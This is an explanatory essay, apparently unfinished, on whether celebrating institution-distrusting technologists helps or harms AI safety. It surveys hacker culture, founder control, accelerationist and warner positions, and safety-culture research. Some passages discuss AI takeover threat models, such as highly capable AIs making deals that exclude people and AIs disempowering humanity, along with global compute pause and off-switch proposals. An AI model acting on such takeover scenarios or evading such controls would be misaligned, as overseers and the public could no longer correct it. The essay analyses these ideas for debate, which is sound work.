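# Does celebrating maverick technologists who distrust institutions help or harm AI safety?

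## What a maverick technologist is and where the admiration comes from

A maverick technologist is someone who builds or judges technology independently and has a reputation for rejecting the authority of institutions. An institution here means a body whose rules remain in force when its members change, such as a regulator, a court, a university, a standards body or a professional association. The technology industry has admired mavericks for decades. Several of them now build, fund or warn about artificial intelligence, and people who work on AI disagree about whether this admiration does good.

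AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including present accidents and misuse as well as the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Celebration here means public admiration that treats a person's defiance as a merit in itself, whether it comes from the press, podcasts, investors or peers. An engineer is celebrated in this sense when people praise her because the licensing board hated her bridge design, rather than because the bridge stands.

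### Independence, distrust and celebration

The same person is often independent, distrustful of institutions and celebrated, so it is easy to credit one of these with the effects of another. Each can occur alone. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) mentions the students who invented MUD, an early program for real-time conversation over a network, because they wanted to play fantasy games. The students were independent, but nothing in the account suggests that they opposed any authority.

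People can distrust institutions while depending on them. In *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, the journalist Steven Levy (1984) describes students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1960 who despised bureaucracies, including universities, but used a million-dollar computer at their own university.

In *Why We Prefer Founding CEOs*, the investor Ben Horowitz (2010) celebrated John Morgridge, who in 1988 became the second chief executive of the networking company Cisco, for his courage and "moral authority". Horowitz otherwise finds these virtues in founders who defy their doubters, but Morgridge was not a founder, and Horowitz does not describe him as fighting any institution.

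Separating independence from contempt for regulators affects what counts as evidence for each. If a lone researcher finds a dangerous flaw that a regulator missed, that is evidence that independence is valuable, but it doesn't yet show whether contempt for regulators deserves praise.

### The hacker ethic

The oldest source of the admiration is the code of conduct that Levy called the hacker ethic. His hackers were programmers who gathered around the TX-0, an MIT computer that almost anyone could walk up to and use. The university's IBM machines stood behind ropes, and staff fed them punch cards. Levy drew six precepts from the TX-0 circle:

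- Access to computers should be unlimited.
- All information should be free.
- Mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
- Judge hackers by their hacking and not by degrees, age, race or position.
- People can create art and beauty on a computer.
- Computers can change your life for the better.

Levy writes that the hackers at the TX-0 "silently agreed" on these principles. Nobody there issued them as a manifesto, so the creed's familiar wording dates from 1984 and comes from Levy, who put "Heroes" in his title. Coleman (2012), in *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls*, notes that academics, journalists and hackers themselves commonly define hackers by this creed.

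The rule about authority rests on the argument that programs get better when everyone can read and change them, which requires information to flow freely. Bureaucratic rules restrict programmers' access to information, so the hackers saw bureaucracy as a fault in the system, to be worked around like any other. Levy also gives a less flattering motive. Young people who were once outcasts had gained power through the computer, and they naturally distrusted anything that might limit that power.

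Most of what followed was harmless. A student named Bob Wagner wrote three thousand lines of code to make the computer behave like a desk calculator, did his homework on it, and got a zero. A few members of the model railroad club, where many of the hackers met, took electronic parts from storerooms after dark, and Levy calls their refusal to see this as stealing "a willful blindness". But he describes a perfect hacker world in which anyone annoyed by a traffic light may open the control box and rewire it. A badly rewired light can kill a driver who never agreed to the experiment, and the ethic as Levy records it has no precept against putting other people at risk. Levy also grants that IBM's machines were reliable, partly because the company stuck to proven concepts.

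### The Californian Ideology

Levy's hackers mistrusted both corporations and governments. In a September 1995 essay in the magazine *Mute*, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught media studies at the University of Westminster, argued that a new creed combined the same suspicion of government with acceptance of business. The essay spread through the mailing list Nettime.

Barbrook and Cameron claimed that writers, hackers, capitalists and artists on the American West Coast had combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with free-market economics. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change along a fixed course, made the two traditions seem compatible. If computers were bound to free the individual and shrink the state, nobody had to choose between them. In the free-market version of this ideology, government should leave entrepreneurs alone because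 only they are "cool and courageous enough to take risks". Admiration had shifted from programmers who resented IBM to businessmen who resented the federal government.

Their main criticism was that the creed overlooked government's role in the history of the technology industry. For its first twenty years the Internet depended almost entirely on the US federal government. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Public money paid for California's highways, irrigation and universities, and its technology firms lived for decades on military contracts. Entrepreneurs who forget this, they wrote, have an inflated sense of their own "creative act of will". They also said the creed ignored poverty and racism, and made political debate look pointless by treating the outcome as settled. Their alternative was Minitel,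 the French network that grew because a nationalised telephone company gave away the terminals.

The history is the stronger part of the essay. Barbrook and Cameron credit amateurs with inventing the personal computer and hobbyists with writing many of the Internet's key programs. They also credit the state, which the creed's believers scorned, with contributing a great deal to computing.

Their portrait of the believers is weaker. Barbrook said in an interview with Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that the two men had been too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area, and had relied on books, magazines and the Internet. Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, which they treated as the creed's monthly bible, replied that the essay was ignorant of economics and that Europe's state-backed technology projects were mostly disasters.

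Later scholars asked why the image of the lone pioneer was so compelling. Turner argues in *Cyberspace as the New Frontier* that an elite of manufacturers, developers, consultants and academics promoted computing as a frontier, partly to benefit economically and partly to manage its anxieties about work that was changing and becoming more mobile. Barbrook told Schneider that the ideology was reappearing around cryptocurrency and AI, with the same mixture of anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs.

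### Founders who keep control

The most recent source of this admiration is a belief, promoted by investors, that founders should run their companies and be hard to remove. Founder control is voting power, board influence or personal standing that lets a founder overrule the organisation's own checks. The usual view had been that a founder should hand over to a professional manager once the product had found its market. When Peter Thiel and two partners launched the investment firm Founders Fund in 2005, they promised never to remove entrepreneurs from their own companies. *No Rivals* (Gabriele, 2025) calls this a direct challenge to the traditional model.

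Google had gone public a year earlier with two classes of shares, one carrying far more votes than the other. The company called this "unusual for technology companies", according to Quartz's *Who really controls a tech company once it goes public*. Its founders told investors who disliked the arrangement not to buy, according to a 2017 column in Fortune.

Horowitz defended this belief with a theory that a technology company dies if it stops finding new products. In his view, hired managers are good at getting the most out of an existing product, while founders are good at finding the next one, a skill that is harder to teach. He called innovation "almost insane by definition", because most people mistake a truly new idea for a stupid one. An investor who accepts this will expect experts to object to a good idea, and will no longer treat their objections as a reason to pause. But experts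 also object to stupid ideas, and the theory gives no way to tell in advance which ideas are good.

His evidence was a list of two dozen great technology companies that founders, or people much like them, had run for long periods, and a business-school analysis of nearly 50 company sales and listings in which founders outperformed hired managers. The list includes only successful companies, so it cannot show how often founders fail. The analysis measured funding, speed, valuation and returns, none of which shows whether a founder-run company harms people outside it.

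In 2012 Mark Zuckerberg told prospective Facebook shareholders that the company followed "the Hacker Way", in which "Code wins arguments" (CNNMoney, 2012). This was close to the precept in Levy's hacker ethic that people should be judged by their hacking. Facebook followed Levy's precept about decentralization less closely, since some of its shares carried more votes than others.

The practice has spread since. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 10% of American companies going public in 2000 had shares with unequal voting rights, compared with about 35% in 2025. They found that the recent growth was concentrated in venture-backed, founder-led technology firms. The largest case is the rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Elon Musk owns about 42% of its equity and controls more than 80% of the votes.

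Admiration may not explain the rise in founder control. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute it to plentiful private capital and to technological changes that reduced companies' need for outside money, both of which gave founders more bargaining power. On that account, founders could have won these terms from investors who did not admire them, and the theory of the brilliant founder could have served as a justification for the deal. The two explanations are compatible, and voting shares are much better evidence of founders' control than of admiration for them.

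Unequal votes also don't reliably keep a chief executive in place. Adams and Ferreira found that chief executives who were in charge at the listing and later left had an average stay of 3.95 years at companies with unequal votes and 4.66 years at the others. Founders did slightly better under unequal votes. Among companies still in the sample seven years after listing, 75% of founding chief executives still held the job, against 67% at the other companies. Adams and Ferreira also warn that any arrangement protecting a founder with good judgement protects one with bad judgement too, which bears directly on safety.

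Critics have attacked the practice for years without much effect. Bloomberg (2018) ran a commentary arguing that "founder-friendly" terms had done too much damage, citing the boardroom fight at the ride-hailing company Uber. The journalist Erin Griffith predicted in 2017 that such terms would soon give way to better governance. Instead, the share of listings with unequal votes in Adams and Ferreira's main sample peaked at just under 40% in 2020–21, then dipped, and had recovered by 2025. Even Horowitz, in a16z's *Ben Horowitz On What Makes a Great Founder* (2026), discusses where people take "founder mode", a hands-on style of running a company, too far.

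### Builders and warners

Mavericks in AI come in two kinds. A builder develops or funds AI and resists outside limits on it. A warner argues from outside established bodies that AI is dangerous. Five people recur in arguments about them:

- **George Hotz** became famous at 17 as the first person to unlock the iPhone for any carrier, and later founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai. He told Fortune (2017) that the best thing regulators could do for self-driving cars was to "stay out of the way of the engineers".
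- **Elon Musk** runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, helped found OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. He has warned about AI for years while building it, so he belongs to both kinds.
- **Peter Thiel**, a co-founder of PayPal, put early money into Facebook, and his firm backed SpaceX and the AI company DeepMind. He also set up a fellowship that gives talented college dropouts $100,000.
- **Marc Andreessen**, Horowitz's partner, co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backed comma.ai. His 2023 manifesto made him a leading accelerationist, someone who holds that AI should develop as fast as possible and that regulation does more harm than good.
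- **Eliezer Yudkowsky**, a self-taught researcher and writer, is the best-known warner. He argues that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone.

Builders and warners both have a low opinion of the institutions that are supposed to manage technology, but they often want opposite things from them. Andreessen wants governments to leave AI developers alone, while Yudkowsky wants governments to agree on an international halt, which would need stronger institutions than any that exist now.

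Hotz's posts suggest that distrust of institutions does little to determine how dangerous someone thinks AI is. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), Hotz, who blogs as geohot, recalled that reading Yudkowsky had once convinced him that AI would soon improve itself at runaway speed. Making hardware at comma.ai changed his mind, because real products are subject to suppliers, faulty parts and shipping times, which no amount of intelligence can eliminate. The day after that post, in *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (2026), he offered to bet everything he had against a sudden AI takeover. By the end of November new models were beating him at some kinds of programming, and he wrote in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026) that he took AI safety more seriously and would support a pause if one could somehow happen by magic. Although his estimate of the danger had risen a great deal in under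 five months, he still distrusted whoever would enforce a real pause, fearing it would centralise power, and he wished for better institutions.

People hold three main positions on whether this admiration helps AI safety. Its defenders argue that established institutions are slow, self-interested or influenced by the companies they oversee, so safety depends on people willing to defy them, and praise encourages more people to do so. Its critics argue that praising defiance encourages powerful people to treat every check on them as an obstacle, even though failures of this technology can harm everyone. Others argue that safety requires disagreement but not the celebration of individual mavericks, and that rules would secure it by protecting dissenters from retaliation and bringing their objections to someone able to act.

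Admiration helps safety if it leads to fewer accidents, earlier warnings, better rules or more willingness to stop, and harms safety if it leads to the reverse. A founder whom nobody can overrule could do either, by halting a dangerous product in an afternoon or by keeping it running over the objections of the whole board. Judging the effect of admiration also requires comparing admired technologists with the same people doing the same work without it. A warning that proves right is evidence in favour of independent judgement, but it supports celebrating mavericks only if admiration brought the warning forward or made someone listen who otherwise would not have.

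## The case that distrusting institutions serves AI safety

People who think distrusting institutions makes AI safer make three separate arguments. The first is that institutions overlook dangers because they reward agreement. The second is that the worst outcome would be one government or a few companies controlling AI, so spreading it widely is a safety measure. The third is that caution also kills people, by delaying useful technology or by giving someone a reason to build a world authority that nobody can remove. Proponents disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some accept one argument but reject another.

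### Institutions reward agreement

The argument about agreement runs like this:

1. People inside an institution depend on colleagues and superiors for pay, promotion and reputation.
2. Raising a danger that those colleagues dismiss puts all of this at risk, and brings little reward even if the danger is real.
3. So institutions tend to neglect unpopular dangers, and people who don't need their approval are more likely to notice them and speak up.

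In *Zero to One* (2014), a book on start-ups written with Blake Masters, Peter Thiel says he asks job candidates what important truth very few people agree with them on. He thinks the question is hard mainly because answering it takes courage.

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues that institutions fail predictably where the people who decide gain nothing from deciding well, where they cannot get the information they need, and where no single member can leave a bad arrangement. One of its examples is intravenous feeding for infants who cannot absorb food. The standard American formula, made with soybean oil, damaged some infants' livers, while a fish-oil version already in use in Europe lacked American approval. Doctors knew about the problem, but none could fix it alone.

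Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, think AI is another such case. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) argues that the pace of AI caught governments and voters "flat-footed", and that neither the labs nor the wider research community is treating the danger seriously. Yet it supports its warning by pointing out that the three most cited living AI scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction, so it relies partly on the authority of the most respected members of the community it criticizes.

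In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, blames centralised judgement for the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, both university professors, had pressed the organisation on this in an appeal published in July 2020 with the support of 239 scientists. The case supports the claim that a central body can ignore a danger, but the people who spotted this danger were not mavericks but scientists working inside other institutions. Academic tenure exists partly so that people can disagree without losing their jobs. A defender of the argument could reply that tenure let these scientists speak but did not make anyone listen.

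*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen published in October 2023, uses the same argument against people who fear AI. Andreessen lists as enemies institutions that he says once sought the truth but have decayed, and credentialed experts who face no consequences for their mistakes. According to Business Insider, he also names "risk management", though he insists that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Andreessen thinks the conformist opinion is that AI is dangerous, while Yudkowsky thinks it is that AI is manageable. An institution that rewards agreement could exaggerate a danger as easily as neglect it, so the argument can't settle which of them is right. The only way to test that is to check the record of who warned of what, and when.

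Independent people also raise false alarms. To guard against this, Yudkowsky recommends asking whether each institution's incentives favour the right answer, and testing one's own judgement with predictions and bets. This is good advice, but it requires listening to critics, which independent people may not do. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel responded to Andreessen's manifesto with counterarguments, Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

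### Spreading AI widely

The case for spreading AI starts from the premise that advanced AI will give whoever controls it a large advantage over everyone else. Any controller, elected or not, may be mistaken or abusive, and people with much weaker AI could not correct it. If many people hold comparable systems, each can resist the others. On this view, wide access prevents the worst outcome, even if it makes smaller harms more common.

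Hotz makes this argument with few qualifications. His later company, tiny corp, aims to "commoditize the petaflop", which means making large amounts of computing power affordable for ordinary buyers. In a filmed August 2023 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that no single AI would suddenly outgrow the rest, and that many AIs would compete and keep one another in check. Yudkowsky replied that AIs far more capable than people could make deals with each other that excluded people. Hotz doubted that such machines could ever trust each other enough to make such deals. Neither man could point to evidence, because no such machines existed. Hotz has since grown more worried about AI, but he still fears centralised power.

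Andreessen relies on markets because he thinks many competing firms will discover more than a central planner could, and that competition will lead them to pass most of the benefit on to the public.

### Whether the distrust extends to founders

If concentrated power is the danger, a founder who controls a very large company should worry these writers as much as a government does. Andreessen partly agrees. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* notes that he counts "cartels" among his enemies. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that large AI companies should build as fast as they can but should not win rules that shut out start-ups, and that open-source AI should spread freely. He therefore objects to corporate power mainly when the state protects it, and expects competition to restrain other corporate power.

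He also responds to people who think founders gain too much. The manifesto cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. But this estimate of financial gain doesn't address the worry about how much control founders have. Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX regardless of how much value the rest of the world gets from rockets.

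Thiel is further from the ideal of dispersed power. His book *Zero to One* defends monopolies, which he defines as companies so good at what they do that no rival offers a close substitute. He thinks competition eats up profits and only a monopolist can afford to plan for the long run. He does distrust big companies when they act together. According to The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, he called the scoring of companies on environmental and social standards an "ideological cartel" and funded an investment firm to oppose it.

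That essay attacks the idea that such men are outsiders. It argues that they have enormous fortunes and a reputation for predicting the future, and that they also own or invest in the places where people argue, as Musk did with Twitter and Andreessen did with the newsletter platform Substack. An investor who backs a bad company eventually loses money, as those who believed in the office-rental firm WeWork did. Someone with enough political power can instead change conditions to fit a bad forecast, while admirers keep criticism away. The essay is a polemic that argues from examples, and it doesn't measure how much influence owning a platform gives. But Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due at Schumer's AI forum eight days after publishing the manifesto.

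Buterin is the most even-handed in his distrust. In 2023 he complained about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained), and he has since made the same complaint about companies that say they care about safety.

The occasion was Buterin's dispute in late 2026 with the blogger Scott Alexander. Some people argue that employees who think their lab is endangering the world should resign at once and tell the press and governments why. They call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander opposed it because he wanted to keep Plan C available as a fallback. Under Plan C, the more safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make a very powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

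Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that Plan C would have the same result as openly nationalist calls for American dominance, because in both, people who believe they are the good side build the dangerous thing first. According to a summary of his essay in EconoTimes, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), if several labs followed Plan C, each would come to see the others as a threat.

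Alexander's reply, quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, was that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sides against Alexander but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. Both camps would welcome a pause, but they disagree about whether anyone deserves to be trusted with a lead if no pause comes.

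### Whether access helps defenders as much as attackers

Buterin also criticises people who want AI spread widely but pay too little attention to defence. He argues that where attacking is easier than defending, dispersed power brings a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in power permanently. He adds that dispersing power does not, on its own, adequately address the possibility that AIs disempower humanity as a whole.

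His alternative is d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, here those that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, open-source vaccines and software with a mathematical proof of correctness. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which filtered air has already slowed the virus. With 60% of people wearing masks when a pocket tester beeps and staying at home if they test positive, the virus dies out within two months. Much of that equipment is not yet in wide use.

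Wide access probably works better in some fields than in others. A programmer can find a software flaw with the same AI an attacker uses and send the repair to every user within hours. Someone who engineers a disease needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to make and test a vaccine, then deliver it to billions of people. This supports Buterin's preference for clean air over relying on faster vaccines alone, since a filter works against a virus that nobody has identified. The order also matters, because attackers benefit first if powerful AI spreads before the filters do.

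Buterin replies that closed AI leaves most countries dependent on a few firms. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his view that publicly available model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, can widen access to defensive tools. But a developer who publishes weights can't recall them after learning that they help attackers more than defenders. Buterin has separately suggested physically splitting a model's weights between countries so that no single organisation holds them all.

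Unlike Andreessen and Hotz, he also accepts regulation of developers if AI turns out to be very dangerous soon. He first proposes legal liability. It would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and extend to the companies that offer or build AI, because they can afford to pay. He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable, to give everyone a reason to secure their machines.

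If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army and none of the three bodies could reserve industrial AI for itself. Any one of them could still halt industrial AI everywhere, or bargain by threatening to. Buterin calls both liability and the chip controls stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

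### The cost of delay

Andreessen's best-known claim about caution is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". In the passage, which TechRadar reprinted, he mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. It is plausible that AI would prevent deaths and that slowing it down would postpone this, but he doesn't estimate how many deaths it would prevent or how soon. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) objects that the argument also ignores the lives AI could end.

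Nuclear power is better evidence that caution can cause deaths. AI for Less Suffering's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* records Andreessen's complaint that the precautionary principle held back reactors. Under that principle, roughly, a new technology should wait until its makers show it is safe. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. The reactors that governments were too frightened to build would presumably have prevented more. The comparison with AI holds only if AI accidents, like reactor accidents, leave people able to learn from them.

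As a rough calculation, suppose AI would prevent a tenth of the 60 million or so deaths that occur each year. A year's delay would then mean 6 million more deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). If AI would prevent every death, the threshold is 0.75 points.

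Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, so for them a useful year of delay would easily meet either threshold. Someone who puts the risk near zero, or who thinks a pause would only let careless developers catch up, would see the same year only as a loss. They disagree about how likely catastrophe is and whether waiting makes it less likely, and anyone who calls delay murder is assuming an answer to both questions.

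In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) offers more evidence than Andreessen but, like him, gives no estimate for AI. He cites a century of life expectancy figures, in which the world wars and the Great Leap Forward are dips in a very large rise, and concludes that delaying technology by even a decade is extremely harmful. That rise came from technology as a whole, including sewers that governments built and medicines that regulators tested. Buterin treats AI as a special case that deserves unusual care.

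Buterin also asked his social media followers whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, they would prefer a monopoly on it or a ten-year delay. They chose the delay by a wide margin on all three platforms, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but their answers show how fear of concentrated power can lead people to accept the delay that Andreessen calls murder.

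### An authority nobody can remove

Thiel's objection to caution is political. He set it out in four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, which newspapers reported from recordings, and in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that June. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could each destroy civilisation, and fear of this can persuade people to give up their freedom.
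2. Someone could develop such technologies almost anywhere, so complete control over them would require one authority able to watch everybody.
3. An authority with that reach and no rival could last indefinitely, however badly it ruled.
4. So people should fear a world government that promises safety as much as the disasters it promises to prevent.

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who gains power before the end of the world. Thiel suggested that a modern Antichrist would want to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

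Buterin quotes a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that sends video and sound to be analysed by machine, so Thiel did not invent the idea of total surveillance for the sake of safety. The claim that restraining AI requires such a world is harder to support. Training the most powerful models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count without watching anyone at home. Countries have also limited the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government. Thiel's strongest reply would be that computing keeps getting cheaper, so inspectors would have to look at ever smaller machines. Buterin's guess that supercomputer tasks will run on laptops in five years supports that reply, as does his doubt that holding technology back can work forever.

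Douthat asked whether Thiel might be helping the ruler he fears. Thiel co-founded Palantir, whose data-analysis software armies, police forces and intelligence agencies use, and a world government would presumably want such tools. Thiel answered that many scenarios were possible and that he didn't think he was doing that. His answer doesn't address what would stop a later owner or government from using the tools differently. His argument gives a reason to limit any power that nobody can remove, including a founder's.

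In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), Peter Thiel hoped people could escape politics through cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea. He wrote that the fate of the world might depend on "a single person" who builds the machinery of freedom. If so, much depends on that person's judgement, and Thiel describes no way for anyone else to correct it.

### Three manifestos compared

The same distrust can lead to very different policies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one prominent text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded DAIR after leaving Google, and it concentrates on harms that AI already does to marginalised groups. The paper examines each text using four sets of questions, about the future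 it describes, who holds power, what science and technology are for, and how much people can still change.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future | Probable extinction unless AI development stops | Growth and abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order | Labs and researchers are not serious enough | Builders create progress and regulators obstruct it | Elites and markets hold power that communities should share |
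| Science and technology | May escape human control | Can solve any material problem | Political, and sometimes better not built |
| Human agency | A short time left for governments to act together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Collective action from below |

All three texts express dissatisfaction with the people now in charge, but they propose different policies. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI, Andreessen wants no government interference, and DAIR wants affected communities to decide, with the right to refuse a system altogether. Distrust of institutions is therefore a poor guide to what someone would do. It matters more which institutions they distrust and what they expect to happen if nobody intervenes.

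Oldenburg and Papyshev instead conclude that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy, which narrows the choices that governments consider. They would rather governments test policies on a small scale, record actual harms and adjust. Their charge of fatalism seems too strong for MIRI, since *The Problem* lists among its key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Someone can predict what will happen if people do nothing and still believe that people can act. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge the objection that people might not get a second chance to learn from experience if an AI is beyond human control.

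Three texts cannot show how common these views are, or whether other people in each camp share them. Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for manifestos, which people write to sound decisive, so the sample probably exaggerates the distance between the camps. Buterin fits none of the camps, since he wants faster technology, dispersed power and a way to pause AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev did not trace how such ideas reach policymakers, leaving that to future interviews. They also did not compare admired authors with obscure ones, so their results can't show whether Andreessen's or Yudkowsky's fame made anyone more willing to act on what he wrote.

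## The case that celebrating mavericks harms AI safety

Critics of this admiration worry mainly about what it does inside organisations. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. When people praise a founder for ignoring rules and experts, ignoring them starts to look like a sign of ability.
2. Employees and directors stop objecting to what the founder wants.
3. Warnings about faults no longer reach anyone who would act on them.
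4. The faults reach the public and hurt people.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Accident researchers have described in detail how organisations lose warnings and disasters follow. Business researchers have found that praise is associated with more risk-taking by some chief executives. There is much less evidence that praise for defiance in particular silences people.

A separate objection is the unilateralist's curse. As more well-meaning people become able to take a harmful action alone, it becomes more likely that one of them will. This would apply even to people nobody admires.

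### How organisations lose warnings

Accident researchers use "safety culture" to mean the shared habits that make it normal to report danger, question seniors and stop work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model classifies cases.

They argue that a good score doesn't make a system safe, because accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. One healthcare model chose patients for extra care by using their treatment costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this. Finding such a fault requires people who look at the whole system and managers who listen to them.

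The best-known case of managers failing to listen is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber ring that sealed a joint in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damage to these rings on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying, and in 1996 she called the process the "normalization of deviance". A part behaves in a way its design doesn't allow, the shuttle returns safely, and engineers and managers decide that the damage is acceptable. That decision becomes the new standard, so similar damage on the next flight no longer alarms anyone. Before Challenger's last launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly that flying in temperatures below the rockets' design limits raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from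 stopping the launch.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the programme would still have had about a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38).

Critics of mavericks can argue that a founder's record misleads people. Each time the founder ignores a rule and nothing bad happens, the next rule looks less necessary, and public praise encourages people to attribute the record to skill. The argument is plausible, but the Challenger disaster does not fit it well. NASA was a government agency with formal reviews, and the managers who approved the launch were not celebrated rebels. If anyone resembled a maverick, it was the engineers who kept objecting. An organisation can evidently fail to act on warnings without an admired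 founder, so ending the admiration would not be enough to prevent such failures.

Kroll and colleagues describe similar failures in companies where nobody wants bad news. At Meta, the chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the resulting run on deposits destroyed it.

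Companies sometimes hear a clear warning and don't act on it. According to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, Meta briefly banned "beauty filters" on Instagram in 2019 and asked 18 experts whether the filters harmed adolescent girls' self-image. All of them said yes. Meta brought the filters back, and Mark Zuckerberg later explained that telling people they can't express themselves in this way is often "overbearing". The experts did object, so if Meta was wrong, the problem was that it was free to ignore them.

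Kroll and colleagues list several signs of the same hazards in AI: safety reviewers who cannot veto a release, executives who talk about an AI race, companies that route research on harms through their lawyers and publicists, and developers who treat test scores as proof of safety. The list rests on analogy and published examples, and doesn't measure how common these practices are. In the historical cases, researchers start from a disaster and look back for causes, so they can't tell how many organisations with the same bad habits never had a disaster.

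Kroll and colleagues put less weight on character than many critics of mavericks do. They object to inventors and "titans of industry", such as Henry Ford, who used their technical authority to claim control over what their inventions did to society. But they argue that individuals will always make some bad decisions, and that these cause accidents only when the system's structure allows it. On this view, a reckless founder is dangerous mainly when the organisation lets the founder overrule everyone else, and admiring such founders is harmful to the extent that it makes this easier.

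### Why nobody can simply install a safety culture

A company that accepted all this might try to replace its maverick culture with a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues warn that this rarely works. They think culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. Following the scholar Susan Silbey, they say engineers tend to treat it instead as an operating system that someone can install. A good culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

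The same problem affects smaller remedies. A company can appoint an official critic, but in experiments, a team member assigned to play devil's advocate has little effect if the others regard the dissent as an exercise. Requiring engineers to document every decision can also produce paperwork that nobody uses.

Kroll and colleagues give an example from the technology industry of something that does work. The engineers who keep large internet services running agree with their managers in advance on an "error budget", which is how much a service may fail. A service that aims to work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that allowance, new features are postponed. Leaders can often override the rule, but the engineers deliberately make this difficult, and a review follows. The arrangement works partly because downtime costs the company money.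 Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

An error budget depends on leaders being reluctant to override it. A founder whose admirers love stories of overridden rules may be less reluctant, and might even gain from another such story. This seems to be one of the more likely ways that celebrating mavericks could cause harm, but it is an inference from how error budgets work, and Kroll and colleagues do not test it.

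### What praise does to chief executives

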